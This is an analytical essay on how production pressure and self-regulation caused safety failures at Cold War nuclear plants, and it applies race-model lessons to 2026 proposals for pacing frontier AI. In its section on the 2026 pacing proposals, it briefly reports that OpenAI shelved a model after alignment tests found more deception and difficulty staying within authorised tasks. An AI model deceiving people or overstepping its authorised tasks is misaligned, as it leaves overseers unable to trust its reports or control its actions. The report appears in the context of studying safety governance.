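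*Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* (Goodwin and Powell, 1988) describes some of the incidents on the list. In 1960 operators restarting a reactor let its power rise more than 12 times faster than was considered safe. In 1970 two fuel rods melted. The memorandum's author, G. C. Ridgely, blamed many of the incidents on "gross procedural violations".

The technical report *Source Rod Failure and Subsequent Decontamination* (Longtin, 1973) describes another melting, or perhaps the same one, and shows how such violations happened. In November 1970, a rod used as a neutron source overheated and melted while hanging in the air above a reactor. A radiation alarm went off between 5:00 and 5:30 a.m., but someone silenced it and nobody investigated until the next shift. The cleanup took three months and 850 people, although very little radioactivity left the building.

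Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told reporters that 26 of the 30 incidents came before 1980 and that none had harmed a worker, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). But the earlier period lasted 23 years and the later one only six, and two of the five reactors closed in the 1960s. Adjusted for both, the rate was about 0.30 incidents per reactor per year before 1980 and 0.22 afterwards. With only four incidents in the later period, it's hard to be sure that the rate fell at all.

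The best-documented case is the restart of P-reactor in August 1988, which Peach (1988) reconstructed for Congress in *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River*. The reactor had been idle for four months with a large amount of tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in warheads, still inside. Tritium slowly decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and holds back the chain reaction. Nobody had allowed for this, so the operators had to withdraw the control rods much further than predicted. The discrepancy was about one and a half times the largest on record at the plant. They told their supervisor, who discussed it with the engineer responsible for the prediction, and they kept raising the power.

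The reactor couldn't sustain that power, and the operators shut it down on August 9. The Department of Energy approved another restart the same day, relying on an explanation from Du Pont that nobody had reviewed. Six days later, the department learned that the discrepancy was twice as large as it had thought. Peach later concluded that workers and the public had not been in danger, but nobody in the control room knew that at the time.

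The military certainly needed tritium. Half of it decays every 12.3 years, so the military constantly has to top up its warheads, and Pentagon sources were warning of a critical shortage by the next summer. John Herrington, the energy secretary, admitted that officials had often overlooked safety to keep weapons production on schedule. Yet investigators found from interviews that the reactor staff would do the same again in the same situation. This points to neglect, because people under pressure usually know what they are risking, and the staff did not see a risk.

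The slow response to warnings also suggests routine neglect. In 1981 a task force recommended better training in reactor technology. Inspectors repeated the advice in 1986, and Du Pont was still developing the training programme in 1988. According to Goodwin and Powell, a 1987 National Research Council study found a backlog of about 200 unexplained reactor incidents.

All three working reactors at Savannah River had stopped by August 1988, but the errors continued. In January 1989 operators damaged pipes and valves after a routine test of an idle reactor, and managers took nearly three days to report it. *Management Blamed for A-Plant Errors* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that officials blamed complacency. The managers presumably wanted to restart the reactor soon, so there was still some pressure, but no production was at stake that weekend. Savannah River looks mainly like a case of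 neglect, which demand for tritium made harder to correct because production kept taking priority over repairs and training.

### Whether good management can prevent accidents

Race pressure and neglect are both failures of management, and some theorists doubt that management is the real problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee (interactive complexity), and a fault spreads before anyone can stop it (tight coupling). Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

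High-reliability theory is more hopeful. Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where dangerous operations run with few serious failures. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and front-line staff with the authority to act.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying how the United States controlled its nuclear weapons. The absence of accidental nuclear war made this look like a favourable case for high-reliability theory, but luck could also explain it, so Sagan searched the archives for near misses and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a Wisconsin airfield turned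 the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. In Montana, during the same crisis, the Air Force worked around normal safety procedures to get its first Minuteman missiles ready. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

La Porte replied that Sagan had overstated the disagreement between the theories, since nobody at Berkeley had claimed that organisations could be perfect. The objection seems fair, but Sagan's method is still right for a project that hasn't yet had a disaster.

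Accidents at the production plants give each theory some support. Pouring uranium into the wrong tank is a simple mistake in a simple system, and the tenfold fall in criticality accidents suggests that organisations can learn to prevent it. The P-reactor incident fits Perrow's theory better, because no part broke and the trouble came from an interaction nobody had considered. But a Du Pont physicist said the effect could have been calculated if anyone had thought of it, so the incident was hardly inevitable. The overlapping checks also failed there, because the Department of Energy relied on Du Pont's analysis instead of checking it.

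Fewer of these accidents were probably inevitable than Perrow's theory implies, because most of the faults at these plants had fairly ordinary remedies, such as a narrower tank or a roll of chart paper.

### Signs that a manager can check

A manager who suspects race pressure should look at what people do when a safety task conflicts with a date. Requests for exemptions that cite the schedule are an obvious sign, as is equipment handling more work than it was designed for, like Mayak's tanks in 1953. If the time between an unexplained fault and the next restart gets shorter as a deadline approaches, people are probably giving up safety to save time.

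Neglect is harder to notice because nobody is arguing about it. The manager has to look for it by comparing the drawings with the actual equipment and the approved procedure with the copy people use. Alarms that staff routinely silence and a growing list of unexplained incidents are bad signs. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that supervisors regularly ask themselves, "When was the last time I saw the job being performed properly?"

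Either race pressure or routine neglect could cause a backlog of repairs. If the backlog began to grow when the schedule tightened, pressure is the more likely cause. The manager can also ask staff what they would do with an extra week. People under pressure will usually name a test they skipped. If they can't think of anything, either the work is in good order or they have stopped seeing the risks, and only an inspector from outside the team can tell which. If they have stopped seeing the risks, extra time alone would do little to help.

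Neglect can affect new projects as well as old plants. At Idaho, the operators' experience fell dramatically in the two years before the accident, and a state AI project that loses its experienced staff could be in the same position while it is still racing.

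## Setting the pace and deciding who can stop work

Managers at the plutonium plants saved time through engineering decisions, such as how long to leave fuel in a pool or when to heat a reactor's graphite. Someone could have insisted on waiting in most of these decisions, but the people with that power were usually also responsible for output.

### Cooling times at Hanford

Fuel from Hanford's reactors sat in pools of water until workers dissolved it in acid to extract the plutonium. This released iodine-131, which went up a 200-foot stack. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so the longer the fuel cooled, the less iodine it released. Fuel cooled for 30 days holds about 180 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 90 days, because the extra 60 days are 7.5 half-lives (2^7.5 ≈ 180).

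*Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947* (Heeb 1993) reconstructs the plant's operations batch by batch from its records. Its figures show that the early cooling lasted 30 days or longer, whereas the National Academies committee described it as "only a few days".

| Month | Average cooling (days) | Fuel dissolved (tons) | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | 36.4 | 70.8 | 88,682 |
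| October 1945 | 41.0 | 116.5 | 92,068 |
| January 1946 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 11,753 |
| December 1947 | 98.9 | 49.5 | 261 |

Between September 1945 and December 1947, the monthly release fell by a factor of 340. The amount of fuel fell by only 30%, so nearly all of the improvement came from waiting.

About 60% of the iodine that Hanford released between 1944 and 1947 came out from September 1945 onwards, after Japan's surrender, so the war can't explain most of it. The worst month for releases was October 1945. Waiting would have been a serious problem during the war, because Hanford made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and cooling the fuel for another 60 days could have delayed that bomb until October.

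A longer wait had a much smaller downside in peacetime. It delays every batch by the same amount, but once the pools hold enough older fuel, the plant can produce plutonium as fast as before. If every batch in 1945 had waited another 16 days, the year's release would have fallen by three quarters, or more than 400,000 curies. Managers took more than two years to lengthen the wait from 36 days to 99.

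The rush also came at a bad time technically. Hanford's three reactors all started up between September 1944 and February 1945, and fuel in the hottest part of a new reactor is the first to be ready. That fuel holds the most iodine per ton, and in 1945 it was also cooled for the shortest time.

Hanford had the information it needed to slow down. Its Health Instruments Department sampled the stack gas about every 15 minutes during some runs. Managers could also restrict the work, as they did from June 1945 when they banned daytime dissolving. The obvious place to stop work was the transfer from the pool to the acid tank. A minimum cooling time that production managers could not shorten on their own would have worked there without anyone having to order a stop.

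### How the Windscale fire came about

The causes of the 1957 fire built up over about ten years. Windscale's two reactors, known as piles, were large blocks of graphite with fuel in horizontal channels. Fans cooled the fuel by blowing air through the channels and up a chimney. If the fuel caught fire, the same air would feed the flames and carry the smoke outside.

Terence Price, a physicist at the Harwell research centre, worried about this while the piles were under construction. Nuclear Engineering International reports the objection that nobody could filter the two tons of air that went up the chimney every second. Price took the problem to a superior, and it reached Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft. Cockcroft returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the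 top. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies".

The schedule affected the fuel as well. In 1950 managers decided to trim the fins on the metal cans that held the uranium, because they wanted less neutron-absorbing metal in the core of Pile 1. The timetable left no time to send the cans back to the factory, so staff trimmed them on site (Lowry 2017, drawing on Lorna Arnold's official history). The fins helped carry heat away from the fuel, and smaller fins probably left less margin for error.

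In 1954 the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and ministers wanted to test it before an international ban could stop them. The piles now had to make tritium as well as plutonium, which was beyond their original specification, according to Sky History. Operators loaded them with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, a metal that burns easily. Lithium also absorbs neutrons, so they used slightly enriched uranium to keep the chain reaction going.

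Neutrons knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy, known as Wigner energy, that can later escape as a burst of heat. The piles' designers had not expected this. Operators periodically heated the graphite so that the atoms would move back and release the energy under control. Each treatment interrupted production, and by 1957 managers had lengthened the interval between treatments, which allowed more energy to build up.

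Operators began the delayed treatment on October 7, 1957. The heating seemed to die away too early, so they heated the pile again the next day. Their temperature sensors were placed for normal running and missed the hottest spots during a heat treatment. A cartridge burst and began to burn. Specialists still disagree about whether it contained uranium or lithium. Staff discovered the fire on October 10 and put it out with water the following day, knowing that the water might cause an explosion. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, but a lot of the iodine escaped.

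The piles held lithium cartridges because of the hydrogen bomb, which probably also encouraged the longer interval between heat treatments. The second heating resulted instead from poor instruments and a poor understanding of graphite. Managers could have kept the old interval, and they could have kept lithium out of the piles until someone had tested how it behaved during a heat treatment. Both measures would have reduced tritium or plutonium output, and the organisation that would have made the decision had promised to deliver those materials.

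Cockcroft's filters are the only case in which someone outside the production organisation prevailed, and he was too late to get them into the original design. Price had been right about the filters earlier but lacked the rank to act.

### A model of a race

Managers who cut safety may be making a reasonable choice given what they expect a rival to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice, designed for AI but applicable to other races with a large prize for finishing first.

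Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The capability range, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

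Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One team then considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is *se*ε/μ.
3. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The expected cost is ε/2.
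4. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost: *se*/μ = 1/2, which gives *s* = μ/(2*e*).

Safety can't exceed 1, so each team chooses 1 whenever μ is at least 2*e*. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. If μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. From there, halving *e* raises safety to 1, while halving μ instead lowers it to 0.25.

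With *n* teams the formula becomes μ/(*ne*), so five teams would choose 0.2 where two would choose 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
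| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. Letting teams see each other's capabilities as well as their own doesn't always add further danger, and in the second row it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win.

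The model shows that decent people can end up in a dangerous race, but several of its assumptions fit the plutonium plants poorly. It assumes a finish line, whereas Hanford's worst month came after the war was won. It also assumes that less safety always means more speed. At Savannah River, poor training and maintenance helped shut down the reactors, so neglecting safety eventually reduced output too.

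In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for every team. At Mayak the harm fell mainly on workers and villagers, so the officials who set the pace had less reason to be careful than the model's teams do. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some Cold War leaders may have felt that way, and the model would probably underestimate the risks they would take.

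### Misjudged rivals

All three versions of the model assume that a rival exists and is racing. The American record is a reason to doubt that a government will know whether this is true.

The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that it could not build one in time for the war, and the German work shrank to modest reactor research. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Hanford dissolved its first batch of highly radioactive fuel on December 26. It therefore released almost all of its radioactive iodine into the air after American intelligence had good evidence that Germany, the original rival, was no longer competing.

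The missile gap was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

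Intelligence could also underestimate a rival's progress. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Slowing a project down because of the CIA's estimate would have been a mistake.

In the model, wrongly believing in a rival is as dangerous as having one. A team that knows it is alone would choose complete safety, but if it wrongly believes it has one equal and hated competitor, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts a 50% risk of disaster without gaining anything.

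This is compatible with the finding that information can make races worse, because the danger comes from learning that a rival is close behind. Learning that it is far behind is reassuring. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win. The Alsos findings should have had this effect at Hanford, but by then the Americans wanted the bomb for use against Japan, and later they wanted a stockpile. Good intelligence about a rival helps only if somebody has the job of reconsidering the schedule when it arrives.

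### Proposals to pace AI in 2026

AI companies' employees have described a situation close to the one in the model. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

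The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their request is modest, but it addresses the right problem, because no company in a race can safely slow down unless it can tell whether the others are slowing down too.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with a plan for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps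 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is about what we would expect from the race model. A company that waits alone bears all the disadvantage of waiting, and a law would make its American competitors wait too.

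These waits resemble Hanford's cooling times, but unlike spent fuel in a pool, an AI model does not get safer just by being stored. A 90-day wait is useful only if people spend it testing the model and can act on what they find.

According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a fair concern about the audits and embedded evaluators, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing about the speed limit, because a wait applied to much stronger models would mainly hold back whoever is in the lead.

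Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a related worry but draws a different conclusion. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous, points out that Anthropic is winning it, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This is an argument for having someone other than the developers set the pace, and it would apply equally to a government that ran its own AI project.

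OpenAI itself shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

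This is better than what happened at Savannah River, where operators kept raising the power despite readings they couldn't explain. However, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed the company by perhaps a month or two. It is hard to know whether it would make the same choice if it expected to lose the race as a result.

### Who can stop the work

Authority to stop work can let a worker halt a task on the spot, a manager refuse a restart or a release, or an outside body forbid a project. A rule can also impose a wait automatically, so nobody has to call a stop.

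Giving workers authority to stop work is best suited to dangers they can see. The Department of Energy's current safety rule lets workers at its sites stop work when they discover an imminent danger or other serious hazard to employees. Such a rule could have helped the operator near Tomsk who lost his arms in 1978, if anyone on the shift had recognised the danger. It would have done little about Hanford's iodine, which took years to cause harm, mainly to people miles away.

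| Arrangement | Who can stop work | Are they also responsible for output? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1945 | The Army and its contractor, Du Pont | Yes |
| Windscale, 1957 | The Atomic Energy Authority's managers | Yes |
| Savannah River, 1988 | Operators, Du Pont and the Department of Energy | Yes |
| White House accord, 2026 | Each AI company | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | The government, plus an automatic wait | No, while companies build the models |
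| A state AI project without an overseer | The officials running it | Yes |

Amodei's plan is the only one in the table that gives the power to stop work to someone who doesn't have to deliver the product. That advantage disappears if the government takes over development, because the officials who could block a risky training run would be the ones who had ordered it. In a state AI project, a law written for private companies would therefore need a different body to enforce it.

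A fixed wait is more robust than a power to stop work that someone has to choose to use. At Savannah River the operators, Du Pont and the department could all have refused to restart P-reactor, and none of them did. Anyone who calls a stop has to accept blame for a delay that may turn out to be unnecessary, which is especially hard for a junior employee. Under a fixed wait, the person who wants to go faster has to justify an exemption. But officials may relax the wait under pressure, much as Windscale's managers lengthened the intervals between heat treatments of the graphite, so someone who isn't responsible for the deadline should have to approve any exemption.

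### Losing to a less careful rival

The best argument against all of these measures is that a careful project may lose to a reckless one. If the rival then causes a disaster, the careful project's restraint will have achieved little. Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, rejected a slowdown because of the risk of not being first. Amodei shares some of this concern and opposes a general pause, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

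The race model gives rough numbers for the argument. The cases below assume two teams, with μ and enmity both equal to 1, where neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The middle two cases follow from the same assumptions, though Armstrong and colleagues don't report them.

| Careful team's safety | Rival's safety | Careful team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
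| 1 | 0.5 (doesn't react) | 12.5% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.82 (sees this and reacts) | 33% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 (by agreement) | 50% | 0% |

If the rival doesn't react, the objection is largely right. The careful team gives up most of its chance of winning, and the risk of disaster hardly falls. But if the rival knows the other team is being careful, it doesn't need to cut as many corners to win, so it can be safer too. In the model, the careful team's expected value is then 0.33, compared with 0.25 if it had raced.

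The improvement depends on the rival seeing the precautions and believing in them. A project that slows down in secret gets the outcome in the second row of the table. This is a strong reason to develop the verification tools that the employees ask for in their letter, though a real rival might use the slowdown to pull ahead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

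Even Amodei's shorter waits could use up a modest lead. Four successive waits of 90 days add up to almost a year, although the real delay would be smaller if researchers kept doing other useful work. Whether the United States could wait that long without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is, and American estimates of its rivals during the Cold War were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. A state AI project should therefore regularly check its estimate of the rival's progress, and someone other than the people who set the deadline should do the checking.

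## Separating the producer from the safety regulator

If someone who isn't under deadline pressure has to approve safety exemptions, the government must decide where that person will work. It can let the producer regulate itself, put a regulator inside the organisation with engineers whose refusal production managers can't overrule, or set up an outside regulator that answers to someone else. The United States has tried all three with nuclear technology, and it kept self-regulation, the weakest of the three, for its weapons plants.

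### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission was already making the country's nuclear weapons when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The commission then had to both promote the new industry and protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) calls the commission's functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The country had no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race".

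In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor called a fast breeder within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although his staff were still evaluating the permit application. The commission refused to show the panel's report to Michigan's governor.

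The commission granted the permit on August 2, by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily have done so, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Murray, the only dissenter, believed in the race but still voted to wait.

Walker does not think the commission was careless. The company had agreed to carry out the missing tests, and it still needed a separate licence before it could run the reactor. In Walker's view the commission did not consider growth more important than safety, only more immediate. That is a subtler failure than greed or recklessness, and probably a more common one. A groundbreaking has a date, while a doubt about safety can usually wait for the next stage. (The reactor did start up, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt.)

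Congressional staff considered splitting the commission after this dispute but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the expert panel permanent in 1957, ordered it to publish its reports and required public hearings on reactor applications. The commission separated its regulatory staff from its other staff in the early 1960s, but the same commissioners still oversaw both.

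### How the weapons plants stayed outside the new regulator

President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission on October 11, 1974. It created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate agency for research and development, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over the commercial reactors. The weapons plants went to the development agency and then to the department, which continued to write and enforce its own safety rules. Congress had therefore removed the conflict of interest for commercial reactors but not for the weapons plants, where secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice a problem.

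The contractors who ran the plants had little money at stake. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act set up government insurance for nuclear accidents, because companies refused to go ahead without it. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a power station near Chicago. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, and Congress added $500 million, a figure Walker calls rather arbitrary. The act also let the commission indemnify its own contractors, so the government would pay if someone sued them over a nuclear accident. This was a reasonable way to get firms to take on dangerous work and to ensure that victims got paid, but it weakened contractors' financial reason to be careful, and the weapons plants had no outside regulator to make up for that.

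The Department of Energy also argued that the hazardous-waste law of 1976 did not apply to its weapons plants. Its lawyers relied on an exception for activities under the Atomic Energy Act. They pointed out that the waste law gave states a role in issuing permits, put other agencies in charge of standards and required access to information that might be secret. The Department of Justice's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) rejected this argument. It concluded that the plants generally had to obey the waste law and that the department could claim exemptions only from particular requirements, such as one that would reveal weapons secrets. A state could not close a plant by refusing it a permit.

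The ruling covered only chemical waste, and the department kept control of most radioactive waste. Two months later a federal court reached the same conclusion about the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, according to ELR's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984). The court also found that Y-12 was discharging pollutants without a permit under the clean water law. The department had never claimed to be exempt from that law.

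### Uranium dust at Fernald

Fernald, near Cincinnati, made uranium metal for the reactors at Hanford and Savannah River. A private company, National Lead of Ohio, ran it for the government until 1985. The work produced uranium dust, which the plant relied on filter bags to catch. In late 1984 the public learned that one set of filters had let nearly 300 pounds escape. Neighbours also learned that uranium had contaminated several private wells and that officials had known this since 1981.

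Residents sued the company in January 1985. It replied that it had followed the government's instructions, and documents from the case showed that officials had known about the releases for decades. According to Time, the Department of Energy acknowledged in 1988 that Fernald had released thousands of tons of uranium waste into the air and water. A later reconstruction for the federal health authorities estimated that about 310 tonnes of uranium had gone into the air. That is more than 2,000 times the amount in the leak that came to light in 1984, so a regulator who investigated only accidents would have missed nearly all of it.

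The case ended in 1989 with a $78 million settlement, which the Department of Energy paid because of the indemnity. The money funded medical checks, among other things. The state of Ohio had also sued over waste at Fernald, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine the federal government for past violations of the waste and water laws. A few months later, 16 years after passing the waste law, Congress changed it to let states fine federal plants for breaking it.

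### The Rocky Flats fires and the FBI raid

Rocky Flats, a plant about 16 miles from Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire in air, so workers handled the metal through gloves fixed into the walls of sealed boxes. In September 1957, plutonium ignited in one of these boxes and set its plastic walls on fire. The flames burned through the building's exhaust filters, and smoke carrying plutonium went up the stack.

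A much larger fire spread through another production building in May 1969. Most of the filters held this time, and firefighters stopped the flames before they broke through the roof, but the damage ran to tens of millions of dollars. Much of the fuel was plastic and pressed wood that the plant had installed to shield workers from radiation, so managers had increased one danger while trying to reduce another. But the Atomic Energy Commission had known since 1957 that the boxes could burn, and it had the power to order changes. An outside fire inspector would not have had to weigh the cost of replacing them against a production target.

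Outsiders eventually gained entry through environmental law. On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats for evidence of environmental crimes. The search depended partly on the 1984 rulings. Without them, the department could still have argued that the waste law didn't apply to the plant. Plutonium work stopped that November. According to ELR's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991), a court found two years after the raid that the department was storing hazardous residues at Rocky Flats without the required permit.

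Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in March 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million, less than the performance bonuses the department had paid it in its last few years at the plant. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Rockwell had complained that the government wanted production to continue even though there was no lawful place to put some of the waste. The complaint was self-serving but not absurd, since the department set the production goals and paid the bonuses.

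### Rickover's Naval Reactors

The best argument for self-regulation is the record of Naval Reactors, the office that develops and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. It was part of the same government in the same years, and it was also secret and in a hurry. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, less than four years after Congress authorised it. By the office's own account, its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Outsiders can't check every detail, but a serious accident would be hard to hide from a crew of more than 100 and from people in the ports they visit.

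The Soviet navy also built reactors in secret and in a hurry, with much worse results. A coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten in 1985. Secrecy and race pressure therefore don't fully determine how safe a programme is.

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran Naval Reactors from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982. He held positions in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so neither could easily bypass him. His office approved the designs, materials and operating procedures for naval reactors, and shipyards needed its consent to depart from them. Its representatives in the yards reported directly to Rickover.

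Rickover interviewed every officer who applied to work with the reactors, and crews trained on working reactors on land before they went to sea. His engineers remained responsible for their equipment for years, so they couldn't leave a weak design to a successor. He also went on the first sea trials of most of the nuclear submarines.

Rickover's long tenure helped too. Most naval officers change jobs every two or three years, and someone who will soon leave has less reason to care about a fault that may take ten years to appear. When he retired, President Reagan set an eight-year term for the director, and Congress later wrote it into law. The office was also conservative about technology. It tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf* but went back to water cooling after trouble with leaks.

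It is debatable whether Naval Reactors regulated itself. It designed the reactors, but shipyards built them and the fleet's captains operated them, so in practice it regulated both from the inside. The government's civilian safety experts also reviewed new designs but could not veto them. The people nearest the danger were the Navy's own sailors, who slept close to the reactor, whereas Hanford's iodine mostly reached people who didn't work there and didn't know about it.

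### The loss of *Thresher* and the SUBSAFE programme

The rest of the submarine had no comparable protection at first. On April 10, 1963, USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in water, which may have disabled electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. *Thresher* then lacked the power to drive itself to the surface, and ice probably blocked the compressed air needed to empty its ballast tanks. Some analysts think an electrical failure came first. Either way, the loss of the reactor may have contributed to the sinking, and Naval Reactors' accident-free record doesn't reflect that.

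The submarine had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. At its last overhaul, inspectors had instructions not to delay the ship, and they tested only 145 of the joints with a new ultrasonic method. About 14% of those fell short of the standard. If the rest were similar, about 400 joints in total were defective.

The Navy responded within the year by creating SUBSAFE, which covers only the parts that keep water out and help a flooded submarine to surface. For each of these parts, the shipyard must keep written proof that the material, the work and the tests were right. A submarine without that proof cannot be certified and may not dive to its full depth. SUBSAFE also splits responsibility between three groups. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but may choose only from options that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a safety office audits the result.

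Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines improved in other ways over this period, but the difference is so large that SUBSAFE probably accounts for a good share of it.

### Whether other organisations can copy the Navy

The Department of Energy has tried to bring the discipline of Rickover's programme to its own weapons plants. James Watkins, a retired admiral from that programme who became energy secretary in 1989, sent teams of inspectors to the plants. This isn't a clean test of the approach, because the Cold War ended and most of the plants never went back to full production. But the inspectors found many problems in plants that the department had supposedly been checking all along, which suggests that its earlier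 checks were inadequate.

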